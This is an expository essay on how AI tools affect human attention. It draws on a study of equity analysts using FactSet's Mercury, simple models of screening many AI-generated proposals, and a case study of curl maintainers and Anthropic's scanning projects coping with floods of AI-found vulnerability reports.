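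To measure the contents, they had a language model, GPT-4o-mini, read each report in short sections and list its distinct sources, topics and methods of analysis. Sources could be texts, tables or figures, and topics could concern the company, its industry or the wider economy. The model also classified each item by whether it pointed to higher or lower earnings. Two students checked 198 sections and found that the model had missed or misidentified about 3 per cent of sources, 11 per cent of topics and 9 per cent of methods. Its accuracy was not significantly different on reports that used FactSet.

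The researchers used a difference-in-differences design, which subtracts the change in other reports over the same period, because comparing only FactSet reports before and after the launch would have mixed the effect of AI with everything else that changed in 2024. FactSet reports cited about 19 sources before the launch and 24 afterwards, while the figure for other reports stayed roughly level, so the estimated effect is about five sources.

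The design assumes that, without Mercury, both groups of reports would have changed by the same amount. The researchers checked this for report contents by comparing the groups in each quarter of 2023 with their levels in 2022. They found few differences before the launch and a sudden one in the first quarter of 2024. They also adjusted for the report's date, the analyst, and the company and brokerage in that year, so an exceptional year for one company, or a brokerage's decision to demand longer reports from January, should not distort the result much.

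### Richer reports and worse forecasts

After the launch, FactSet reports used 26 per cent more sources, covered 24 per cent more topics and used 21 per cent more methods than before. A conventional statistical method for counting topics gave a smaller increase of 16 per cent. The number of figures rose faster than the number of tables, and forecasting methods increased more than other kinds of analysis. This pattern fits what Mercury could do.

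Much of the extra material came with extra length. When the researchers compared reports of similar length, the increase in sources fell from about five to a little over two. The larger increase is still real, since a report with more to cover will naturally be longer, but somebody had more pages to check.

FactSet reports also became about three percentage points more likely to appear within three days of an earnings announcement. Across the whole sample, 29 per cent did. The gain in speed is less certain than the increase in contents, because it was no longer statistically significant when the researchers reweighted the reports to make the two groups more alike, or when they adjusted for changes from month to month.

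The analysts' forecasts, meanwhile, became less accurate relative to their peers'. The measure of accuracy is (m − e) / s, where e is the error of the analyst's own forecast, m is the median error of all analysts' forecasts for the same company in the previous 90 days, and s is the standard deviation of those errors. A higher score is better. If an analyst's forecast is wrong by 6 cents a share, the median error is 10 cents and the standard deviation is 8 cents, her score is (10 − 6) / 8 = 0.5. The measure accounts for some companies being harder to predict than others.

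The average score in the sample was 0.435, no doubt partly because a new forecast can use more recent news than the older ones it competes with. The estimated effect of FactSet after the launch was −0.157. In the example, that would add about 1.3 cents to the error and remove a little over a third of the average report's advantage. Xue and colleagues compare this with a 2019 study by Hirshleifer and colleagues, which found that when analysts issued several forecasts on the same day, their accuracy fell by 0.225 with each one-unit increase in a forecast's rank in the day's sequence.

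The researchers still found a fall in accuracy after changing the analysis in several ways. The estimate ranged from roughly −0.10 to −0.20 on the same scale, depending on which reports they compared and what they adjusted for. The weakest estimate, −0.097, was only marginally significant and came from adjusting for each analyst's particular strengths with each company. Investors also traded about 21 per cent less, relative to the average, in response to FactSet reports after the launch. But this difference almost disappeared when the researchers adjusted for monthly changes, so it is weak evidence that the reports had become less useful to investors.

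### Busy analysts

If limited attention caused the decline, it should have been larger among analysts with less attention to spare. The researchers tested this by splitting the reports in three ways: by how many companies the analysts followed, by the size of their team, and by whether they revised forecasts for at least two companies that day. They then repeated the comparisons with a machine in place of the analysts.

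| Group of reports | Estimated change in analysts' accuracy | Estimated change in the machine's accuracy |
|---|---:|---:|
| Analysts who follow many companies | −0.174 | +0.025 |
| Analysts who follow fewer companies | +0.044 | +0.001 |
| Smaller teams | −0.191 | −0.002 |
| Larger teams | −0.020 | +0.073 |
| Forecasts for at least two companies that day | −0.205 | +0.031 |
| Forecast for only one company that day | −0.066 | −0.005 |

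Accuracy fell significantly in each of the three groups with heavier workloads and in none of the groups with lighter ones. But a significant fall in one group and a non-significant fall in another don't prove that the groups differ. Xue and colleagues tested the differences directly and report p-values of 0.029 for the number of companies, 0.069 for team size and 0.092 for busy days. These p-values are one-tailed, so they count only differences in the predicted direction. Two-tailed values would be roughly double, and none would meet the usual 0.05 threshold. The consistent pattern is suggestive, but the evidence that workload made the difference is weaker than the evidence that accuracy fell.

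The workload measures may also reflect things other than attention. A small team may lack an expert whom a larger one has, and an analyst who follows 35 companies may know each of them less well. The comparison between busy and quiet days comes closest to changing an analyst's workload without changing her knowledge, but it produced the least certain difference. Busy days are also often unusual in other ways. When news affects a whole industry, analysts have to revise several forecasts and may find each one harder to get right.

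The researchers thought conflicting evidence was part of the difficulty. They scored each item in a report as +1 if it pointed to higher earnings, −1 if it pointed to lower earnings and 0 otherwise, and used the standard deviation of these scores to measure disagreement. The measure is 0 when all items agree and 1 when they split evenly between positive and negative. Disagreement rose by 0.016 in FactSet reports after the launch, and reports with more disagreement had less accurate forecasts.

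The increase in disagreement can explain only a small part of the decline in accuracy. A one-unit increase in disagreement was associated with a fall of 0.256 in accuracy, so an increase of 0.016 would correspond to a fall of about 0.004, less than 3 per cent of the total fall of 0.157. Analysts may have struggled with the volume of evidence, or with differences that a score for direction misses. For example, two sources can both predict higher earnings but disagree about how much higher, and why.

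The researchers also found no signs that analysts were publishing padded or hasty work. FactSet reports did not become more repetitive or harder to read, and accuracy did not fall more in reports published soon after an earnings announcement than in others.

### The machine benchmark

The extra information from Mercury might have contained errors or material unrelated to future earnings, in which case even an analyst with unlimited time might have done worse by relying on it. To separate this possibility from a limit on how much people can process, Xue and colleagues gave the information to a machine.

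They used a random forest, a method that combines the predictions of many decision trees, each built from a different random sample of the data. The model had 66 inputs for each report. Of these, 45 counted the items of each type that pointed towards higher earnings, lower earnings or neither, with high or low confidence. Three summarised the report's signals and tone, 16 described the company's finances and other characteristics, and two gave the average and median of other analysts' recent forecasts. The researchers trained the model on 70 per cent of the data and used it to predict earnings for the rest, repeating this 100 times with different random splits. They kept all the reports about one company in one year on the same side of each split, because otherwise the model could have learned the earnings from one report and appeared to predict them from another.

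The machine's typical error was about 14 per cent smaller than the analysts', by a measure that penalises large misses heavily. More importantly, its accuracy did not fall for FactSet reports after the launch. The estimated change was +0.018, statistically indistinguishable from zero, compared with −0.100 for the analysts in the same exercise. The machine did no worse on reports from busy analysts either. If the new information had been poor, or if analysts had begun using FactSet mainly for companies that were harder to predict, the machine's accuracy should have fallen too.

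The comparison is clever, but the machine did not depend on the new information as an analyst might, because it also had the company's finances and other analysts' forecasts. A machine that used only those would have shown no decline, however bad the report was. The machine also received counts rather than contents, so a false sales figure that misled an analyst would never have reached it.

A separate test partly answers this objection. The researchers tested whether the positive and negative items in a report still predicted the company's later earnings, and found no significant change for FactSet reports after the launch. But the estimate was imprecise. The ability of positive items to predict the direction of earnings could have fallen by about half and still been within the usual margin of error. The researchers also acknowledge that the machine may have learned from later years' data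 when predicting earlier years, which no analyst could do. This may have inflated its overall accuracy, but it doesn't obviously explain why the analysts' accuracy fell after the launch and the machine's didn't.

The benchmark therefore makes bad information a less likely explanation, but it doesn't show that people were limited by attention rather than by knowledge or incentives. It also covers only the information that analysts had put into their reports, not everything Mercury had shown them. The analysts had already noticed this information but apparently combined it badly, which can count as a failure of attention only under a definition as broad as Ocasio's.

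### Platform citations as a stand-in for AI use

The researchers could see which platforms analysts cited, but not what they typed into them, so a report that cites FactSet may have been written without Mercury. An analyst could have downloaded a table from FactSet in 2024 just as she had in 2022. Another could have used ChatGPT for a report that cited only Bloomberg.

Some evidence suggests that the citations reflect AI use. The share of reports citing FactSet rose from about 25 per cent in the third quarter of 2023 to about 50 per cent by the end of the sample. Reports that cited other major platforms showed no comparable changes in contents or accuracy, so a general improvement in financial databases is unlikely to explain the changes in the FactSet reports. In a small sample, an AI-text detector also classified more of the FactSet reports as AI-written after the launch, though the result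 was only marginally significant.

Other evidence suggests that AI use was still limited. By the end of its 2024 financial year, FactSet's programme for previewing AI products had a little over 50 clients in banking, investment and wealth management. Citations of Refinitiv, a competing platform, were falling rapidly while citations of FactSet rose. Some analysts may have changed platforms because of price or their employer's contracts, and an analyst still learning a new system may make mistakes unrelated to AI.

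Xue and colleagues argue that such misclassification makes their estimates conservative. For example, if only a third of the FactSet reports had involved AI and the rest had not changed, an average effect of −0.157 would imply an effect of about −0.47 in the reports that did. This reasoning is sound if the misclassification is unrelated to accuracy, but it fails if changing platforms itself affected forecasts or if AI tools were improving the forecasts in the other reports.

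The sample is narrower than its size suggests. JPMorgan and Wells Fargo produced about 60 per cent of the reports. The researchers also left out reports that were shorter than five pages or repeated an earlier forecast.

The AI in the study is also old. Mercury was in its first version, the last reports date from October 2024, and AI was far weaker then than it is today. A current system can do much more of the work of checking and reconciling sources, which might leave an analyst with less to read, but it can also produce far more material for her to check. The estimate of −0.157 is therefore a poor guide to what would happen in 2026. But an analyst's access to information can still improve without a matching improvement in her ability to use it.

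### Studies in which AI helped

Other researchers have found benefits. Bertomeu and colleagues (2025) used Italy's one-month ban on ChatGPT to study how losing access affected the accuracy of analysts there. Xue and colleagues cite that study as evidence that AI tools improve forecasts, and one by Sheng and colleagues (2026) as evidence that they improve investment returns. Analysts seem less sure. In a survey by Christ and colleagues (2025), only 9 per cent said that AI made their forecasts more accurate, while 55 per cent were concerned about accuracy or bias. But people can misjudge whether a tool has helped them, so the survey doesn't disprove a measured improvement.

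The findings can be compatible because the tools did different jobs. Analysts mainly used ChatGPT for routine work such as summarising text, which saves time. Mercury could also save time, but it found more evidence for analysts to consider. A tool like Mercury may therefore fail Simon's test of whether an information system saves more attention than it uses.

Suppose an analyst normally spends two hours reading a company's documents. If a tool summarises them well enough for her to finish in half an hour, she has 90 more minutes for her forecast. Another tool cuts an hour of searching to ten minutes but finds five more sources, each of which takes 20 minutes to check. It saves her 50 minutes of searching but adds 100 minutes of checking. If she has the extra 50 minutes, she may make a better forecast. Otherwise she has to skip some of the checking or take the time from something else.

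Workload alone would not explain why the studies' results differ. The FactSet analysts with lighter workloads showed no clear change in accuracy, whereas the Italian analysts benefited from AI, so the difference between the tools must matter too.

The studies could also agree because of how the FactSet study measures accuracy. It scores analysts against one another, so FactSet users' scores could fall because other analysts improved. If ChatGPT helped analysts in 2024, as it apparently had in Italy, and those without FactSet relied on it more, FactSet reports would look worse even if their forecasts were no less accurate than before. A different measure of error wouldn't solve this, because the design would still compare FactSet reports with the rest. Reports that cited other platforms showed no significant improvement, which counts against this explanation, but the researchers could not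 see which of those analysts used ChatGPT.

An experiment could distinguish these possibilities. A brokerage could randomly assign its analysts a tool that only summarises, a tool that also finds new sources, or no AI tool, and record their forecast errors in cents per share on busy and quiet days. If the attention-based explanation is right, the tool that finds new sources should do the most harm on busy days, which is also when the summary-only tool should help most.

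## Calculating how many options are worth having

A tool that supplies more sources or ideas is useful only if someone can tell which are good. In *Two Faces of Search*, Knudsen and Levinthal (2007) pointed out that a behavioural theory of choice rests on two claims, that people have to find or construct their options and that they evaluate those options imperfectly. Formal models of how organisations learn had taken up the first claim and largely ignored the second.

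Three small models illustrate how much evaluation can matter. They are not part of Ocasio's theory, and they don't estimate what happens in any real firm.

Suppose the bicycle company asks an AI system for ways to keep water out of its connectors, and the quality of each proposal is drawn independently from the same normal distribution. About one proposal in six will be more than one standard deviation above average, and about one in 740 will be more than three above.

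### Reading ten proposals out of a thousand

In the first model, the company receives N proposals but its engineers have time to read only K of them. Reading a proposal shows them exactly how good it is, and they adopt the best one they read. If they choose the K proposals at random, the expected quality of the one they adopt is m(K), the expected maximum of K draws from a standard normal distribution. When K is 10, m(K) is 1.54. m(K) does not depend on N, so reading ten random proposals out of 10,000 is worth no more than reading ten out of 1,000.

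If the engineers could read all 1,000 proposals, they could expect the best to be 3.24 standard deviations above average. Screening the proposals with a program first can close much of this gap. Suppose the program's scores have a correlation of 0.5 with true quality, and the engineers read the ten proposals with the highest scores. Those ten score about 2.65 standard deviations above average. Because the correlation is 0.5, their true quality is on average only half as far above, about 1.3. Their quality still varies a good deal, so choosing the best of the ten adds about another 1.4, for a total of 2.7. To do as well by reading at random, the engineers would have to read about 160 proposals.

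| Proposals received | How the engineers choose what to read | Number read | Expected quality of the best one read |
|---:|---|---:|---:|
| 1,000 | At random | 10 | 1.5 |
| 10,000 | At random | 10 | 1.5 |
| 1,000 | Screen with a correlation of 0.5 | 10 | 2.7 |
| 1,000 | Screen with a correlation of 0.5 | 20 | 2.9 |
| 10,000 | Screen with a correlation of 0.5 | 10 | 3.0 |
| 1,000 | Screen with a correlation of 0.7 | 10 | 3.0 |
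| 1,000 | They read everything | 1,000 | 3.2 |

Having ten times as many proposals doesn't help engineers who randomly pick which ones to read. If they use the screen to pick, it helps about as much as improving the correlation from 0.5 to 0.7.

A screen's scores need to correlate with what the company wants, but a screen can easily measure something else. *From Individual to Social Imitation* (2026), a simulation of firms copying practices from each other, found that looking at more options makes up for a noisy signal but not for an irrelevant one. In another simulation, *Improving Today, Narrowing Tomorrow* (2026), firms gained by judging how well a practice would work in their own organisation, but screening practices by the original firm's performance did not increase their total value.

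Levinthal's later book, *Evolutionary Processes and Organizational Adaptation* (2021), describes a subtler mismatch. A project team that perfects the technology first will show quick progress and survive an early review. A team that works on technology, manufacturing and marketing together looks worse at that stage, but its early results better predict how it will finish. Levinthal also warns that generating many different options achieves little if the organisation screens them all by one criterion.

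Dai and Liu (2026), in *Decision and Support Mechanisms under Platform Information Overload*, use a similar model in which some items are irrelevant to the reader. If a share ρ of N items is relevant and she can read K, she reads on average ρ × min(N, K) relevant ones. If she has time for 20 items and a tenth of the feed is relevant, she reads two relevant items on average whether the feed has 100 items or 200, but the longer feed takes more effort to sort through.

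Dai and Liu ran an experiment on the same idea, though they did not estimate this formula. They used a language model to simulate 90 applicants to Chinese universities. A feed of twenty real online items did not improve the applicants' choices and made them report more anxiety. Short advice from a mentor who knew each applicant's exam rank raised admissions from 90 to 99 per cent. However, the mentor knew nothing about their interests, and the applicants moved towards subjects they cared about less. Simulated applicants are weak evidence about real ones, but the result shows how a screen can improve results on its own measure while worsening them on another.

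### Spreading attention over everything

Engineers who feel obliged to consider every proposal may give each one less time instead of leaving most of them unread. In the second model, they divide a fixed budget of attention equally among all N proposals. The score they give each proposal equals its true quality plus a random error. The variance of the error is cN, because doubling the number of proposals halves the time for each, which doubles the variance. This is related to the capacity constraint in rational inattention, with the capacity shared among options.

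The scores then have a variance of 1 + cN, so the highest score is on average m(N) × √(1 + cN). True quality accounts for 1/(1 + cN) of that variance. Multiplying the average highest score by this fraction gives the expected quality of the chosen proposal, m(N)/√(1 + cN). Adding proposals raises the numerator, because the best of a larger group is better, but also raises the denominator, because the engineers become less able to recognise the best one.

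| Number of proposals (c = 0.1) | Expected score of the winner | Expected true quality of the winner |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 | 0.62 | 0.52 |
| 5 | 1.42 | 0.95 |
| 13 | 2.53 | 1.10 |
| 30 | 4.09 | 1.02 |
| 100 | 8.32 | 0.76 |
| 1,000 | 32.58 | 0.32 |

When c is 0.1, the best result, about 1.10, comes from 13 proposals, though anything from 12 to 15 is almost as good. With 1,000 proposals, the company would do worse than if it considered two properly.

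*Optimal allocation of finite sampling capacity in accumulator models* (Ramírez-Ruiz and Moreno-Bote, 2021) derives the same formula for a person who must decide in advance how to divide her time among noisy options. The paper's "capacity" is 1/c, which is ten here. When capacity is very small, it is best to examine exactly five options, whatever the distribution of quality. When capacity is large, the best number of options grows more slowly than capacity. For example, with ten times as much attention, the bicycle company should consider about 50 proposals, roughly four times as many as before, and the expected quality would rise from 1.10 to 1.84.

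In their model, she can ignore the surplus options. The engineers could likewise pick 13 of the 1,000 proposals at random, leave the rest unopened and still expect 1.10. The fall to 0.32 comes from dividing their attention equally among all 1,000.

The model also assumes that the engineers learn nothing until they have spent all their time. If they can work in two rounds, they can benefit from having more proposals. Suppose they spend half their time glancing at 50 proposals, giving each a score that correlates at about 0.3 with quality, and the other half on the five with the highest scores. The expected quality of their choice is about 1.3, better than anything they could achieve in one round. Even with 1,000 proposals, two rounds give about 1.0. But this assumes that a glance can be as short as they like, whereas opening and understanding a real proposal takes some minimum time.

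### Why the winner disappoints

In the second model, the winner's score is on average higher than its true quality, and the gap grows quickly with the number of proposals. With 100 proposals, the winner's score averages 8.32 and its true quality averages 0.76. This happens even if nobody exaggerates and each score, taken alone, is as likely to be too low as too high, because choosing the highest score selects for luck as well as quality.

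*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes this effect in decision analysis. In an example with three options, each estimate has an error with a standard deviation of one. If all three options are truly worth zero, the highest estimate is 0.85 on average, so a person who relies on it should expect to be disappointed by that amount. If the true values are one unit apart, she picks the best option 73 per cent of the time, but her average disappointment is still 0.54. The original paper gave 0.22 for this case because of a simulation error, which Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected.

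The usual remedy is to move each estimate towards the average before relying on it, moving less reliable estimates further. In the second model this means multiplying every score by 1/(1 + cN), which reduces 8.32 to 0.76. All the proposals received equal attention, so the adjustment doesn't change which one wins, but it may show that the winner isn't worth adopting.

When proposals receive unequal attention, the adjustment can change which one wins. Suppose one proposal scores 3 after a careful assessment with an error variance of 1, and another scores 4 after a quick look with an error variance of 4. The adjusted scores are 1.5 and 0.8. Without the adjustment, careful assessment puts a proposal at a disadvantage. *Decision System Engineering* (Arbuzov, 2026) gives the example of ten people bidding for something worth the same to all of them. If one bidder knows its exact value, he wins only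 when the other nine all guess too low, which happens about once in 500 auctions. A proposal that engineers had assessed exactly would win just as rarely against nine equally good ones that they had only skimmed.

How much to adjust the winner's estimate depends on how much the options truly differ, which people often don't know. *Valuing Winners* (2026) compared ways to correct this estimate in experiments, and different methods did best in different conditions. Cross-fitting, which uses separate parts of the data to pick the winner and to estimate its value, did best when the treatments were similar.

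A disappointing result is also a poor reason to abandon the chosen proposal. With 13 proposals, the chosen one delivers less than half of what its score predicted, but it is still much better than the average proposal. *Cautious Exploitation* argues that when feedback is noisy, organisations need to be able to persist with good choices as well as find them.

### When every item needs a decision

A company choosing a connector seal needs only one good proposal and can discard the rest. But each safety report or security flaw may matter, so the third model counts the items that nobody has dealt with. If *a* items arrive each week and people handle *h*, the backlog grows by *a* − *h* items per week.

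In his talk *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, Daniel Stenberg (2026), who leads the open-source data-transfer tool curl, cited a test from Contrast Security's *The Hidden Cost of AI Security Scanners*. An AI scan of a program with 1.8 million lines of code took seven hours, cost $315 in fees and returned 3,560 possible security flaws. At 30 minutes each, an engineer would need 1,780 hours to review them, about 85 per cent of a working year. At $72 an hour, the review would cost about $128,000, or 400 times as much as the scan.

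Contrast Security sells security software and recommends watching programs as they run, so it had an interest in showing that scanners are expensive. The 1,780 hours are a projection, since Contrast did not review all 3,560 findings, and it acknowledged that many would not deserve a review. But 30 minutes may be too little for those that do. Stenberg says that assessing a vulnerability report takes hours to days. If the average were four hours, the same list would take 14,240 hours, nearly seven years' work for one engineer.

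Suppose the engineer can spare 20 hours a week, enough to handle 40 findings. A single scan would keep her busy for 89 weeks. If the company repeats the scan every week and a tenth of the findings are new each time, 356 arrive while she handles 40, so the backlog grows by 316 a week. A second engineer would reduce that growth only to 276. If new findings join the end of the queue, a serious flaw found in a later scan waits longer than one found earlier.

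Cutting arrivals to exactly 40 a week would not be enough, because arrivals bunch together. In the simplest queueing model, with random arrivals and random handling times, the average number of items in the system is u/(1 − u), where u is the share of the engineer's capacity that the arrivals require. That average is nine when u is 90 per cent and 99 when u is 99 per cent. An organisation that has to respond quickly therefore needs some spare capacity, which will look idle in a quiet week.

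### Generating more, screening better or stopping

Generating more proposals makes sense when people have time to read more than they receive, or when they have a screening method that works. Otherwise, the next hour or pound is better spent on screening or on more readers. An organisation can check which case applies by asking whether anyone would read or score the next hundred proposals. If not, they would add nothing to the decision, however little they cost.

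The company can also calculate when to stop reading. Suppose that one standard deviation of quality is worth £10,000, an average proposal is worth nothing, and reading one takes an engineer three hours at £50 an hour. Reading another is worthwhile as long as the expected improvement on the best proposal so far is more than the £150 it costs to read. The engineers should therefore stop as soon as they find a proposal at least 1.78 standard deviations above average. About one in 27 is that good, so they would read 27 on average and gain £17,800 after paying for their time. This is Simon's satisficing with a calculated standard. At least one of the first 100 proposals would be good enough 98 per cent of the time, so without a screen the company would hardly ever need the other 900.

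The calculation requires the engineers to know the distribution of quality. Auster and Che (2025), in *Pandora's Box Reopened*, studied someone who doesn't know it and searches in a way that minimises her greatest possible regret. She often becomes more likely to choose nothing as the number of options grows. The evidence on whether real people do this is mixed. Dai and Liu cite one meta-analysis of choice overload that found an average effect close to zero, and a later one that found a reliable effect after accounting for conditions such as task difficulty.

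For items that each need a decision, the stopping rule compares the cost of a review with the chance that it finds something. A review in Contrast's example costs $36. If one finding in fifty is a real flaw, the company pays $1,800 in labour for each real flaw it finds, which is cheap for a flaw that could expose customers' data but expensive for one that nobody could exploit. The company could start with the 1,000 findings the scanner rated high-severity, which would take 500 hours to review. However, in a smaller test, Contrast found that the simple scanner gave very different risk ratings to code that worked the same way, so its ratings might correlate little with real danger.

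Improving the proposals may help more than generating more of them. If every proposal improves by half a standard deviation, so does the best one, and nobody has to read more proposals. Contrast also tried a more elaborate scanner, with a specialised AI agent for each type of flaw, and got better findings. But it estimated that fees for the full program would be $43,000 to $107,000, and the total cost, including review, $65,000 to $150,000. The simple scan cost about the same in total, mostly for engineers.

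### Assumptions that would change the answer

The models assume that proposals are independent, but those from a single AI system may be variations on a few ideas. If every pair has a correlation of 0.75 in quality, the expected best of 1,000 is 1.62, barely above the 1.54 expected from ten independent proposals. A larger supply would then add little, even with perfect evaluation. The models also assume that quality is normally distributed. If this understates how much better the rarest proposals are, the models undervalue a large supply, and a company looking for an exceptional invention may have good reason to want thousands of candidates.

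The conclusion would reverse if an automatic test could accurately measure every proposal's quality at almost no cost. The engineers could then use all the proposals, and the expected best would rise from 3.24 with 1,000 proposals to 3.85 with 10,000. Each further tenfold increase adds less, but the gain may well be worth having when proposals cost pennies. The backlog would also disappear if the test could decide on each item without human review.

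AI can already do some checking for much less than an engineer would cost. Elastic's *Agents vs. agents* describes the software company's AI system for assessing reports of security flaws. Each assessment costs about $2, whereas a senior engineer would need 30 to 60 minutes. The system agreed with human decisions on 85 per cent of 764 past reports. When a claim looks plausible, it may try to reproduce the flaw on a temporary machine, and it succeeds about half the time. A person still makes the final decision, but Elastic aims to reduce that work to minutes. At five minutes each, reviewing Contrast's 3,560 findings would take 297 hours instead of 1,780.

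Agreement of 85 per cent is weaker evidence of good screening if most reports are worthless. If people reject 80 per cent of reports, a program that rejected everything would agree with them 80 per cent of the time and miss every real flaw. Elastic's system does better than that, but judging it as a screen would require knowing what share of the real flaws it rejects.

Several AI checkers may not be much better than one. Contrast had three models from different companies vote on each finding, and security engineers judged half of the findings that survived the vote false. Arbuzov shows why extra judges can add little when they share a bias. If twelve judges' biases are correlated at 0.9, averaging their scores removes bias only about as well as 1.1 independent judges would. The average will also look more precise than one judge's score, so people may trust it too much.

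Some options can't be checked without a lot of time or money. Levinthal's book distinguishes offline evaluation, in which people assess an option without adopting it, from online evaluation, in which they have to try it. Aircraft designers once had to build and fly a plane to see how it behaved, but wind tunnels and later computer simulations let them learn some of this without flying it. The bicycle company can test a new seal by soaking it in water overnight, but if the AI system suggests hourly bicycle rental, the company may have to run a trial in one city for a year to find out whether customers want it. It might manage two such trials at a time, however many new businesses the system suggests.

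## A worked case: AI-found software flaws awaiting human review

During 2026, AI systems found security flaws in software faster than people could check them. Several of those involved publish their figures, so outsiders can follow the findings most of the way from discovery to repair and see where they stopped. The findings have to pass between organisations. Most software contains open-source components maintained by small teams, often of volunteers. Whoever finds a flaw in such a component depends on the maintainers to fix it but has no say over how they spend their time.

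### From a report to a fix

One such component is curl, the data-transfer program that Daniel Stenberg leads. It has perhaps thirty billion installations, in phones, cars, televisions and servers. *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (Stenberg, 2025) describes how the curl team handles security reports. Each report arrives in a private tracker, and one of seven experienced maintainers usually replies within an hour. Several of them then assess the claim, which takes hours to days. They dismiss most reports. Some describe ordinary bugs, which the team moves to its public list, and a few describe vulnerabilities, which are bugs that an attacker could exploit. For each vulnerability, the team agrees on a severity (low, medium, high or critical), writes a patch, and publishes an advisory with a number from CVE, the public catalogue of known flaws. Users are protected only once they install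 a version that includes the patch.

The person who finds a flaw now supplies much less of the attention needed to deal with it. Building a demonstration that triggers the flaw used to be difficult, but Stenberg (2026) wrote in *ignore the slop* that it now takes a prompt or two. The maintainers still do nearly everything else. According to Stenberg's October slides, fixing a confirmed flaw is usually quick, and better reports take longer to assess. AI also makes the reports longer, and they are often repetitive and run to hundreds of lines.

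### False reports, then good ones

From April 2019, curl paid people who reported real vulnerabilities, paying out more than $100,000 for 87 of them. For years, over 15 per cent of reports were confirmed. Then AI-written reports began to arrive, describing functions that did not exist and crashes that had never happened. In 2025 the confirmed share fell below 5 per cent. Stenberg announced on his blog that payments would stop at the end of January 2026, to remove the incentive to submit made-up reports.

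False reports had practically disappeared by spring, but ending the payments may be only part of the reason. HackerOne, the company that hosted curl's scheme, found that other open-source projects with bounties, such as Ruby and Node, had no meaningful increase in reports, so money alone had not caused the surge at curl. AI models had also improved. Michael Catanzaro, a developer of the Linux desktop GNOME, described the same change in quality in *The Era of Software Quality, or the Era of Ostriches?* (2026).

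The good reports came in larger numbers than the bad ones had. Stenberg gave the figures below in *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), in other posts, and in the 24 October and 21 November 2026 issues of his weekly email, *Daniel's week*.

| When | Reports reaching curl | Share confirmed as vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2025 | Less than half the 2025 rate | More than 15% |
| 2025 | 3–4 a week by September | Under 5% |
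| April 2026 | About twice the 2025 rate | 15–16% |
| May 2026 | More than one a day | Not given |
| Late October 2026 | About ten a day for several days | Not given |
| Week to 21 November 2026 | 8 in the week | None |

If the team received three and a half reports a week and 5 per cent were real, it would find a real vulnerability about every six weeks. At seven reports a week, with 15 per cent real, it would find about one a week. The number of reports had doubled, but the number of vulnerabilities to patch and document had grown about sixfold.

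In May, Stenberg spent almost all his days on the list of reports, and his wife raised concerns about his hours for the first time. In October, he spent most of a week sorting new reports. If each report took four hours, ten a day would occupy five people full time.

Reading the reports left the maintainers less time for other work. In his email of 14 November 2026, Stenberg wrote that the team was struggling to find time to develop curl at all.

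### A serious flaw gets through

In the autumn, Anthropic reported a flaw in curl that the curl team rated high severity, only the third with that rating since 2021. Stenberg (2026) explained in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* that the team brought the next release forward by a few weeks to fix it. According to his email of 16 October 2026, the team paused work on the other waiting reports for a few days to finish the release, and published 24 vulnerabilities with it.

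The team had not overlooked this report in its crowded queue. A serious report could still be waiting unread, but the team's rough screening makes that less likely. In *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, Stenberg (2026) wrote that the team could quickly place over 90 per cent of submissions below high severity, and that it was basically unheard of for a researcher to understate a problem. If reporters who misjudge severity almost always overstate it, the team can treat the claimed severity as an upper limit and leave the reports claiming lower severity until last.

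The same post announced that, from 26 October, people would have to submit reports of low or medium severity to curl's public list. Anyone can see there which reports still await a decision and dispute the team's verdict, as Stenberg (2026) set out in *Scrutinize our assessments*. The team had considered dismissing all low-severity reports but decided it couldn't, because the CVE system has an appeals process. If curl refused to give a real vulnerability a CVE number, somebody else would issue one. In Ocasio's terms, the appeals process is a rule of the game that directs attention, except that people outside the organisation made it.

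Stenberg hoped that public handling would spread the work over more people, and it may have done. By 21 November more than 200 people had contributed code during the year, a record, and newcomers were picking up bugs from the public list. This is consistent with a shortage of attention having delayed the work. However, the number of contributors had been rising before the change, partly because AI was giving people the help and confidence they needed to contribute. Stenberg also now spends more of his own time reviewing what they send.

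### Forty-five reports in one email

After Anthropic found the serious flaw, curl joined Anthropic's OSS Scanner, a free service that scans important open-source projects. On 5 November an automated email arrived with 45 claimed vulnerabilities, one of medium severity and 44 of low. Stenberg added them to the public list over several days to reduce the impact on the team.

In *curl on OSS-Scanner*, Stenberg (2026) reports that the team initially classed five findings as low-severity vulnerabilities, 36 as ordinary bugs and three as not bugs. One finding described a vulnerability that its own proposed change would have created.

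By these figures, 41 of the 45 reports, or 91 per cent, described a real problem, but only 11 per cent described a vulnerability, so the service looks better or worse depending on which percentage is quoted. The 11 per cent also depends on curl's policy, because the team had recently raised its threshold for calling something a vulnerability. Earlier in the year, about 43 per cent of reports had turned out to be ordinary bugs, compared with 80 per cent here. Many concerned situations that no user had ever met.

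The maintainers did not misallocate their attention in this case. They read all 45 reports within two weeks and reclassified most of them, so they rejected those claims after considering them rather than neglecting them. On 18 November, 11 of the 41 real problems were still unfixed, and nobody had analysed another 23 ordinary bugs that came in the same email. Those 23 bugs may be waiting for attention, but few people would want the team to put them ahead of the confirmed vulnerabilities.

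Another 25 findings, all of low severity, arrived in the first week of December. According to *Daniel's week* of 5 December 2026, the team postponed them until after the release on 9 December, which would include 19 newly published vulnerabilities. The email shows that the team chose to wait, which was sensible if the flaws were no more severe than claimed. An investigator who had only the dates might have concluded that nobody was reading the queue.

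### Project Glasswing's queue

Curl's maintainers have seen what they are postponing, but much of what Anthropic's models have found has not reached any maintainer. In April 2026 the company launched Project Glasswing, which gives partners in industry and open source access to its Claude Mythos model to find flaws in critical software. Anthropic also scans open-source projects itself. Six outside security firms try to reproduce the candidate flaws, judge whether they are real and how serious they are, and write reports for the maintainers. Anthropic sends some other findings straight to maintainers without this check, including when maintainers ask for them. Its public dashboard (Anthropic, 2026) counts how many findings from these scans have reached each stage.

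| Stage | Findings by 2 November 2026 | Who has to supply the attention |
|---|---:|---|
| Claude proposes a candidate | 37,966 | Hardly anyone |
| A security firm reviews it | 6,376 | The six firms |
| The firm confirms it | 6,009 | The six firms |
| Maintainers receive a reviewed report | 1,862 | The firms and Anthropic |
| Maintainers receive an unreviewed report | 3,225 | Anthropic, but mostly the maintainers |
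| Maintainers acknowledge a report | 3,635 | The maintainers |
| Maintainers release a fix | 629 | The maintainers |

The largest gap comes at the beginning, where roughly 28,000 candidates, three-quarters of the total, had neither gone through a firm's review nor reached a maintainer. The gap was also widening. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026), published on 8 October, reported over 29,000 candidates, of which people had reviewed about 6,000. By the November count, Claude had added almost 9,000 candidates and the firms had reviewed a few hundred more.

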